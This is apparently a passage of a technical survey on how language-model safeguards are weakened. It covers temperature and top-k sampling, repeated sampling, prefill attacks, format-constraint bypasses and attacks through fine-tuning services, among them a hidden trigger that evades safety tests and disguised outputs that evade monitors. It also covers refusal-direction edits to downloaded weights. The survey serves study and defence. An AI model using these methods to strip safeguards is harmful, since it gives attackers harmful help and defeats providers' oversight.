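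Here $T$ is the temperature, and the mask $m_t(v)$ is 1 if the rule permits token $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $T=1$ and every token permitted, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Sampling settings change $T$ or the mask, and format constraints change the mask. A prefill fixes the first few tokens, so the formula applies only to the tokens after them. Sending the same request again draws another sample from the same distribution.

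### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Suppose a model has only two possible opening tokens. The first begins a refusal and has a probability of 99%, and the second has a probability of 1%. A temperature of 2 raises the second token's probability to about 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.01%. Temperature also applies to every later token, so a response that gets past the refusal at a high temperature is more likely to become incoherent.

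Two other settings work through the mask. Top-k sampling permits only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling permits the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example, top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ leaves only the refusal, while top-k sampling with $k=2$ keeps both tokens at their original probabilities. Loosening either setting can restore the other token's 1% probability but can't raise it above that. Temperature can raise it further, which is a good reason to expect temperature to matter more. People who run a model themselves can set all three, and so can programmers whose provider exposes them.

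In 2023 Huang and colleagues attacked open models by varying their sampling settings. They ran each harmful request under 49 configurations, drew eight responses from each, and had a scoring model pick the most harmful of the 392. They reported success on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method that computes attack strings. The string method got only one response per request, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

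Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, this time drawing 49 responses under every configuration. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across the configurations, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p settings.

Both results can hold because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, the average success rate is 20%, and more samples don't help. If 15 requests always succeed at a higher temperature and the other 85 succeed 6% of the time, the average is still about 20%, but with 49 samples each, about 96 of the 100 requests will succeed at least once. Huang and colleagues' attack needed both randomness and many samples.

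Later tests mostly found that temperature matters more than top-p or top-k. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested two small reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. When they drew five responses per request from one of the models, the share of requests with five safe responses fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Top-p and top-k made no significant difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that the attack success rate rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8 on one of two benchmarks, with milder effects from top-p and top-k. However, they tested the same two DeepSeek models after extra safety training, so the two studies are less independent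 than they seem.

The effect of temperature is less regular on other models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which covers 876 prompts and four models, the share of prompts whose outcome changed between runs of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet overall compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the responses became less coherent. Raising the temperature seems more likely to make a model's refusals less predictable than to make its average response more harmful.

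*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found a larger effect from top-k. It searched for harmful responses that a decoding rule permits and found them for more than 90% of requests under every top-k setting it tried, notably more than under top-p. This fits the two-token example, since top-k keeps the second most likely token however improbable it is. But the search shows only that a harmful response is possible, and an attacker who samples at random may still need many attempts to get one.

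### Drawing many responses

Repeated sampling needs no special access. Anyone who can resend a request can do it, although the provider may notice the repetition. If 1% of a model's responses to a request are harmful, the chance that 115 independent samples contain at least one is

$$1-0.99^{115}\approx 0.69$$

A model that looks 99% safe in a test with one response per request would therefore give a persistent attacker what they want about two times in three.

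This calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% rate. In practice some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If $h_i$ is the harmful rate for request $i$ and $\bar h$ the average, then the expected share of requests with at least one harmful response in $N$ samples is

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-h_i)^N\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar h)^N$$

because $(1-h)^N$ is a convex function of $h$. Variation between requests can only lower the result. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters $a=0.1$ and $b=9.9$, for example, the average rate is again 1%, but most requests have a rate near zero and a few have a much higher one. The chance of a success in 115 samples is then about 23% instead of 69%. Under this model the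 share of requests that still hold out shrinks roughly as $N^{-a}$, so doubling a large number of samples would reduce it by only about 7%.

Measured success rates do grow this slowly. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for plain harmful requests at temperature 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 12% with one sample, 31% with ten, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. If each sample had had a 12% chance of success on every request, ten samples would have given 72%. For a version of Llama 3 8B trained with the Circuit Breakers defence, the rate rose only from 1% to 13% over 1,000 samples. Nasr and colleagues broke that defence completely with adaptive prompts, so a model that resists resampling can still be vulnerable to better prompts.

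Samples also have to be different attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a mistake in its own experiments, where the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so one set of 100 draws was a single attempt repeated 100 times. Every stored response was real, so inspecting them did not reveal the error. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of all draws, which takes one line of code and would have caught the error.

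Drawing more samples also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one in a batch of 115 about 69% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its test, 50 unaltered requests were sent 100 times each at a default temperature of 0.8. A judge that looked for standard refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, and two other automatic judges put it at 80% and 50%. Manual inspection put it at about 42%, which is still high for an attack that only repeats the request.

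### Prefill

Prefill needs more access than resampling does, but it can be far more efficient. Take a model that opens with a refusal 99% of the time and complies in 90% of the remaining cases. If responses that open with a refusal are never harmful, the overall harmful rate is

$$0.01\times 0.90=0.9\%$$

If a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time but produces harmful content 90% of the time after any other opening, about 0.9% of its responses are harmful. An attacker who prefills the response with a different opening raises that rate to 90% without changing the weights. Without prefill, an attacker who resends the request 115 times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which is still lower than the chance with one prefilled attempt.

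The example assumes that the model treats a forced opening like one it would have written itself. A real model may recover and refuse a sentence later, though how often this happens has to be measured. It may also continue badly because its training included no such openings.

#### The same words in two places

A text-only attacker can ask a model to begin its answer in a certain way, but the model can decline. With prefill, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer directly. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They gave 32 open models text that imitated the start of a cooperative line of reasoning, placed either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's response. The two inputs contained the same words and differed only in the position of the few marker tokens that separate the user's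 turn from the model's.

Placing the attack text at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points when models reasoned before answering and by 5.0 points when they didn't. Placing it at the start of the response raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to check what a user writes but seldom to check text already in their own response. Testing the attack text only in the user's message would therefore miss most of the weakness.

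These rates count a response as harmful if either its reasoning or its final answer is harmful. For nine reasoning models on one benchmark, moving the text from the user's turn to the model's raised the share of responses with harmful reasoning from 6.7% to 26.0%, and the share with harmful final answers by less, from 8.5% to 16.6%.

#### Fifty open models

The largest study of prefill is FAR.AI's *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers prepared five variants of each of 23 strategies, or types of opening, making 115 attempts. As a baseline, they sent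 each request 115 times without prefill.

Two automatic judges scored how much each response would help with the harmful goal, and an attempt counted as a success only if both scores were at least 0.8 out of 1. The judges received the request and the response but not the forced opening. Struppek and colleagues reported two success rates. The first is the share of requests for which any of the 115 attempts worked. The second is the share for which any of the five variants of the model's single best strategy worked.

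The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all 115 attempts, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model. The updated DeepSeek-R1 already gave a harmful response to 83% of requests in the baseline, which used repeated attempts without prefill, so prefill could add at most 17 points. Prefill made a much larger difference for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which had the highest refusal rates without it.

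Giving the baseline the same 115 queries was important because, if it had received only one query per request, part of the increase would have come from the extra attempts and part from the judges having more chances to make a mistake. The judges could still have erred more often on prefilled responses than on ordinary ones, but Struppek and colleagues checked some responses by hand and found only a few errors.

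Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. The type of opening mattered much more than size. The most effective strategy averaged 74% success across six large models, while a generic phrase of agreement, probably the first thing most people would try, averaged about 20%. A developer who tests only that phrase could wrongly conclude that a model resists prefill attacks.

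#### Partial resistance in reasoning models

The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant. The strongest general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and using all of them together succeeded on 75%. GPT-OSS 120B also resisted when the forced text was placed in its reasoning stage, with all 115 attempts together succeeding on only 25% of requests. Its output usually stated that the request was disallowed and then refused it. When the attack made the model skip the reasoning stage, success rose to at least 99%. The figure of over 90% above comes from this version of the attack.

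Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS less capable, lowering its score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points, depending on the strategy. But many harmful requests are for facts and need little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues also wrote an opening tailored to GPT-OSS that kept the reasoning stage. It succeeded on 92% of requests, produced longer responses and lowered the mathematics score by less than five points. Tailored openings raised success on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next to 55%, or 84% when the attack also cut the reasoning short. These models' resistance to general strategies therefore gives less protection against an attacker who has studied them.

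Reasoning can increase harmful output as well as reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that switching reasoning off in the smaller of two DeepSeek models cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 71% to 3% on one benchmark, although the model also became much worse at mathematics. Jiang and colleagues got their best safety results by using prefill as a defence, forcing the reasoning stage to be empty. Li and colleagues, whose models could run with or without reasoning, found that reasoning often increased harmful output for plain requests but reduced it when an attacker forced the opening.

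A likely explanation is that reasoning produces more text in which harmful content can appear, but also gives the model a chance to detect that a response has started badly. The first effect matters more for models with weak safety training. The second matters more for models that have learned to check requests while reasoning, as GPT-OSS appears to have.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In Struppek and colleagues' successful attacks on the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content was almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed it. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained well-organised instructions or working code. That method is right for attackers who run the model themselves and can read everything it writes. On a service that hides or filters the reasoning, the same response might give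 the attacker nothing.

#### How useful the answers are

Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with another attack available to anyone with the weights, which is to edit them so that the model no longer refuses. After editing, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next answered 78% of requests, the other version 92% and GPT-OSS 120B 98%. Prefill achieved roughly the same rates with all strategies combined. A language model then compared the quality of the successful answers. For GPT-OSS, it rated the prefilled answers better in 87% of cases, but for the two Qwen3-Next models it rated the edited versions' answers better in 86% and 92%. Prefill can thus succeed as often as editing the weights and still produce less detailed answers.

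The study doesn't establish how dangerous any of these answers were. Nobody checked whether they were correct, and most requests were general questions that took little technical reasoning. Struppek and colleagues expect most of the answers to be accurate because the models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That may well hold for well-known facts, but it is less certain for the difficult steps of making a weapon. The results do show that refusal training gave these models little protection against someone who could write the first words of the response. Prefill doesn't change the weights, so a defence designed only against weight tampering may have no effect on it.

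### Format constraints

Programmers often need a model's response in a fixed format so that other software can read it. The decoding rule guarantees the format by setting the mask to 0 for every token that would break it, so the model can choose only from the remaining tokens. The customer writes the format description and sends it alongside the prompt, so a filter that checks only the prompt does not examine it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that harmful intent placed inside a format constraint can get past such filters, including on commercial services from OpenAI and Google.

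A provider has to treat the format description as part of the input when it decides what to filter. It can't drop the feature, because a lot of business software depends on it.

### What providers still allow

Anthropic has withdrawn several of these controls over successive versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill to developers for controlling the format of a response or keeping a character consistent. Newer models return an error when prefill is used, and a June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the message: "This model does not support assistant message prefill."

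Anthropic then restricted sampling settings. Its guide for moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a customer sends them, but Anthropic's own interface returns an error for any value other than the default, according to *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's summary of Anthropic's guide.

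| Claude models | Control over the response |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Accepts prefill; accepts temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefill |
| Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 | No choice of temperature, top-p or top-k |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Developers can't force the model to call a tool (an outside program), but can still require a fixed format for what it sends to one |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Reject requests that alter earlier parts of a conversation and then return the model's later reasoning |

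The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Release notes* for developers. The restriction on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 concerns text in the model's own turn. In a long conversation, a developer's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form with each new message. If the developer could rewrite the instructions that came before that reasoning, the model would continue from reasoning it had produced for a different conversation. According to the *Release notes*, this restriction applies to every account using these two models. Anthropic's help page says that developers can instead drop the affected reasoning, and the request then goes through without it.

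These changes leave Claude's customers with far less control over decoding than they had in 2025. Customers can still resend requests and constrain the output format, but they can't write the start of the response on models that reject prefill, or make unlikely tokens more likely on models with fixed sampling settings.

Other providers have offered more. Li and colleagues listed features for setting the start of a response at DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and Mistral in January 2026, and they tried forced openings on several commercial services. The rates below are for one widely used set of harmful requests:

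| Service | Plain request | With a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion feature | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with a set opening | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All of these models now have successors, so the figures don't describe the providers' current products. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative of the low ones, because that model accepted prefill and still refused almost every time. Providers can evidently counter the attack without withdrawing the feature. The result for GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues sent the opening in Claude's message format, and OpenAI's service may have treated it as an earlier, finished message instead of one to continue.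 Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, so its low rate reflects the whole service and may be a poor measure of the model's own refusals.

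## Changing a model through a provider's fine-tuning service

Companies use a provider's fine-tuning service to train a model to sort their emails or write in their house style. An attacker can use the same service to weaken a model's safeguards, but is limited to the provider's training method and to training files the provider accepts.

Write $x_i$ for an example input, $y_i$ for the desired response and $m$ for the number of examples. Starting from the original weights $\theta_0$, the training looks for

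$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p_{\theta}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

which means that it makes the example responses more probable. The formula has no term for keeping the model's refusals. Examples that comply with harmful requests therefore teach the model to comply, and examples that have nothing to do with harm can still disturb its refusals as a side effect.

The provider can screen the training examples, add examples of its own, test the finished model and filter the model's responses once it is in use. It can also limit who may use the service.

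### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers for less than $0.20. They then sent the model 330 harmful requests that weren't in the training examples and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The share graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2 7B Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to about 80%. Because the test requests were new to the models, these results show that the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

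Training on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmful rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions. On Llama 2, the rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage.

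Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse. The damage was uneven. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones, so a customer who tests only a few requests about violence could easily miss the problem.

### Screening the examples

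A provider can screen every example before training starts, but it has to predict from the text what the model will learn. A weak screening tool can miss even obvious cases. Qi and colleagues ran 100 explicitly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning files flagged none of them. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a grading scale, flagged all 100.

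A better moderation tool would thus have stopped that attack, but not another that used ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote. Neither the moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged these examples, yet training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from zero to 87.3%.

Strict screening can also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe although its content was clean and within policy. The complaint is unverified, but any screening of this kind will produce some false alarms.

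By 2025 some providers had better screening of training data, and Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested whether it was good enough. Jailbreak-tuning means training a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, which the attacker then uses in requests. The team, mostly from FAR.AI, attacked five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of the last two), three of Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data, but Vertex AI did not.

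The researchers scored responses to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on the model's willingness to answer and how specific and convincing the answer was. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored close to 1 on models from all three companies, including those protected by screening. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data raised GPT-4o's score to only about 0.35. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models tested.

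A training job cost about $50 on average, and fine-tuning GPT-4.1 took the team ten minutes of work and less than an hour in total. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked scored about the same on a general knowledge test before and after jailbreak-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower afterward. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

Screening still made some difference. On Vertex AI, the researchers could also train on data that a moderated service would probably have rejected. This raised the harmfulness score by about 50 points out of 100 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already highly susceptible to training data that could get past a screen.

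Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on the original models tended to produce more harmful models when used in training, though they had few data points. They advise companies to treat releasing any fine-tunable model as releasing an equally capable version without safeguards. This is prudent advice for a developer deciding which models to offer, but it overstates the risk for a service with good output filters, because the altered model's outputs still pass through them.

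### When every example looks harmless

Better screening tools may not solve the problem if they look at examples one at a time. Suppose a check $g$ gives 1 for an example it flags and 0 otherwise, and the provider rejects a file of $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(z_i) > k$$

Suppose also that the attacker's examples, taken individually, have the same distribution $P$ as those of honest customers. The expected number of flags is then $n\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[g(z)]$ for both kinds of file, whatever the check is. A stricter check that flags more of the attacker's examples would also be expected to flag just as many honest ones. What the model learns depends on how the examples relate to one another, which the check misses because it examines each one separately.

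*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in a less idealised form. Each training example need only pair a permitted request with a response that the original model might well have written. The paper assumes that providers permit harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as translating or classifying it, and that a model's normal responses to such a request vary. Both assumptions are realistic, and a provider that banned all harmful text would lose honest customers such as content moderators. The argument applies to response filters as well as to screening of training data, because a fine-tuned model may learn to produce output that a text filter does not recognise as harmful.

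Davies and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. After each attack, the model correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about explosives. The team then added two monitors built on another OpenAI model, one looking for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. With blocked answers counted as failures, the scores fell only to 96.7% and 82.0%, while the scores for two older attacks fell to 34.4% and 16.4%. Versions trained on data with no harmful text still scored at least 96.7% before monitoring, so a ban on such text in training files wouldn't have helped much.

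The practical danger is smaller than these percentages suggest. A choice between four options conveys at most two bits of information, so an attacker would need many requests to extract instructions of any length. Davies and colleagues didn't test free-form answers, and they doubt that their method is the most practical way to attack a fine-tuning service.

A check that compared many examples might find the pattern. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because training files can be very large and an attacker can make the pattern less regular. GPT-4o mini learned a less regular pattern with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers didn't run a detector on it. Their result therefore shows that a provider can't rely on checking single examples, but not how well it could detect the attack using everything else it can see.

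### Adding safety examples during training

A provider can mix its own refusal examples into every customer's fine-tuning file. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone, the rate of harmful responses was 91.8%. Adding 100 refusal examples reduced it to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. With the harmless Alpaca data, 500 refusal examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did slightly worse.

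The method does not require judging whether a customer is honest, but the defender must control the training. *TamperBench* notes that other defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards also require this control. These defences suit a commercial service but are of little use for weights that anyone can download.

### Testing the finished model

Because a test of the finished model measures its behavior directly, it can detect when a customer has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Screening the training data will miss this problem if the data are harmless.

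OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Honest customers need that information to fix their data, but it also helps an attacker plan the next attempt. In March 2025, Microsoft described a similar process for its Azure service, which screens the training data and then tests the finished model.

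These tests can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester doesn't know about. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. The rate of harmful responses on their benchmark was 4.2% without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it. A provider running the benchmark without the trigger would probably have approved the model.

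Safety tests can also reject harmless models. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training a model to plan data analysis reported that the model failed OpenAI's tests even with a file and settings that had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

A provider can detect attacks better by examining both the training data and the model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives an auditing agent, a language model that investigates step by step, access to the training data and to the model before and after training. In more than 1,400 audits, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. It caught some covert attacks that data screening had missed, but had difficulty with models that harmless training had slightly weakened.

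This answers Davies and colleagues, since the agent isn't limited to single examples, but it is far from sufficient. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 jobs will include 100 attacks. The agent will catch about 56 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest jobs. Only about one flagged job in 19 will be an attack, so a person or a further test has to sort them. An attacker who can make three independent attempts has about an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent. Account bans therefore matter even if each audit is fairly good.

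### Monitoring the model in use

The provider can still put an external filter on the altered model's responses. The filter works without information about how the customer trained the model, and it may catch an ordinary harmful answer from a model that passed every earlier check. It fails when the model has learned to give answers in a form the filter can't decode.

One remedy is a probe on the model's activations, like the one in Anthropic's filters. A probe built for the original model may work poorly after fine-tuning changes the activations. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) therefore trains its probe on activations from many fine-tuned models, some tuned on harmless tasks and others on disguised output. The paper credits this training for the probe's ability to recognise disguises it wasn't trained on. It compares the probe with screening the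 training file, having a Claude model read both the data and the responses, and asking the fine-tuned model to judge its own inputs.

The disguises in that work are ciphers, whereas the responses in Davies and colleagues' attacks are ordinary sentences, which are harder to catch. A probe's success against ciphers is therefore only weak evidence that it would catch those attacks. A provider can also look for patterns across all of an account's requests, but an attacker can hide the relevant ones among harmless ones.

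### Who may train which models

Restricting who can fine-tune a model avoids having to tell harmful training files from harmless ones. Since OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, an attacker can no longer open an account to try an attack, or simply open another after being banned. The restriction doesn't stop malicious existing customers, attackers using stolen accounts, or honest customers whose data accidentally weakens a model's safeguards.

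The customers who remain can fine-tune only older models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini, none newer than April 2025. This limits the harm from a successful attack, because GPT-4.1 without refusals is much less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI is also retiring these models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of October 23, 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and January 14, 2027 for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and their fine-tuned versions. By then, all the OpenAI models that Qi and Murphy and their colleagues attacked will be unavailable through the standard service.

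Other providers' checks are harder to establish, and the information on some of them is more than a year old:

| Service | What customers can train | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and older models; existing customers only | Screens training data; tests the finished model in 13 categories (2026) |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models | Screened training data and tested the finished model (March 2025) |
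| Amazon Bedrock | Claude models | Screened training data (mid-2025) |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | Did not screen training data (mid-2025) |

The entries for Amazon and Google come from Murphy and colleagues' experiments, and either company may have changed its checks since. According to Tessl, both services still offer fine-tuning, so OpenAI's withdrawal leaves attackers with fewer providers to use but doesn't eliminate this route.

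Some companies train an open-weight model for a customer and then give up control of it. The cloud company Crusoe returns the weights, which the customer can run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Together AI advertises custom versions of Qwen, GLM and Kimi models that the customer owns, in *Together Post-Training*. A company like Crusoe could screen the customer's training file and test the model before handing it over, but a customer whose file it rejects can download the same open model and train it without a provider.

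## Changing downloaded weights

Someone who trains a downloaded model on their own machines faces none of a provider's screening, tests, filters or logs. They have no account to ban and no limit on failed attempts, and an attacker who ruins the model can start again from the original file.

The developer also can't respond to an attack on weights that have already been downloaded. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer commits to a defence before release, while the attacker can study the weights and then decide how long to train. Releasing a better-protected model later doesn't help much, because anyone can keep the old one.

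A careful developer would therefore measure what a model can do without its safeguards before releasing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were doing this rigorously, and noted that Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models soon afterwards, was an exception because it first tested what they could do when fine-tuned for harmful uses.

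### Three kinds of change

Fine-tuning works as it does on a provider's service, except that the attacker chooses everything, including the examples, training method and number of steps. The attacker can adjust all the weights, or use much less memory by training only a small set of added ones. Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

A direct edit changes the weights by calculation, without training the model on harmful answers. The best-known kind suppresses the refusal direction. Like fine-tuning, a direct edit produces an altered file that anyone can copy and run.

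To perturb activations, the attacker's software changes the model's intermediate values while it processes a request, leaving the weights file unchanged. The software has to do this again for every request. However, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that suppressing the refusal direction in the activations has exactly the same effect as editing the weights so that the model never produces it. In practice, only the edited weights can be passed on as an ordinary model.

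### The refusal direction

A model's activations at any point are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce activations in different regions of this space. The refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues used to study why attack strings transfer, points from the harmless region to the harmful one.

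Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The first result alone could have come from general damage to the model, but the two together are good evidence that the direction controls refusal.

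Write $a$ for the activations and $\hat v$ for the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The activations split into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$a=\langle a,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v + a_\perp$$

The number $\langle a,\hat v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point towards refusal, and $a_\perp$ contains everything else. Suppressing the direction sets this number to zero and leaves $a_\perp$ unchanged.

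How much the edit shrinks another feature depends on that feature's angle to the refusal direction. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle, the feature loses a share $c^2$ of its squared length. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, $c^2$ averages $1/d$. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 dimensions, so a randomly placed feature would lose about 0.02% on average. Features in a trained model aren't placed at random, and one with a cosine of 0.3 would lose 9%. This explains why the edit can leave most abilities intact, and why it might damage those closely related to refusal.

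Test scores suggest that the edit did no serious damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues report scores for the largest edited model in each of five families. On tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, all five models did worse, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse. Arditi and colleagues consider each of their measures of coherence flawed in some way, but serious damage would probably have shown up in at least one of these tests.

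The estimated computing cost of the edit is less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the edit doesn't require any examples of harmful answers.

With the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the edited Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests. Without it, the rate was 62.9%. The prompt made almost no difference for the edited Qwen 72B. Someone who runs a downloaded model also controls its system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for Llama.

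Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier findings that families of directions, forming a cone, can each control refusal, and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible tasks. Pushing a model along any of these directions still had much the same effect on how often it refused, but suppressing one left other components of refusal in place.

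These findings suggest that suppressing one direction may not remove every refusal, but the remaining refusals don't seem to protect a model very well. The edited models in Struppek and colleagues' study of prefill were much newer than the ones Arditi and colleagues tested, and they still answered most harmful requests.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

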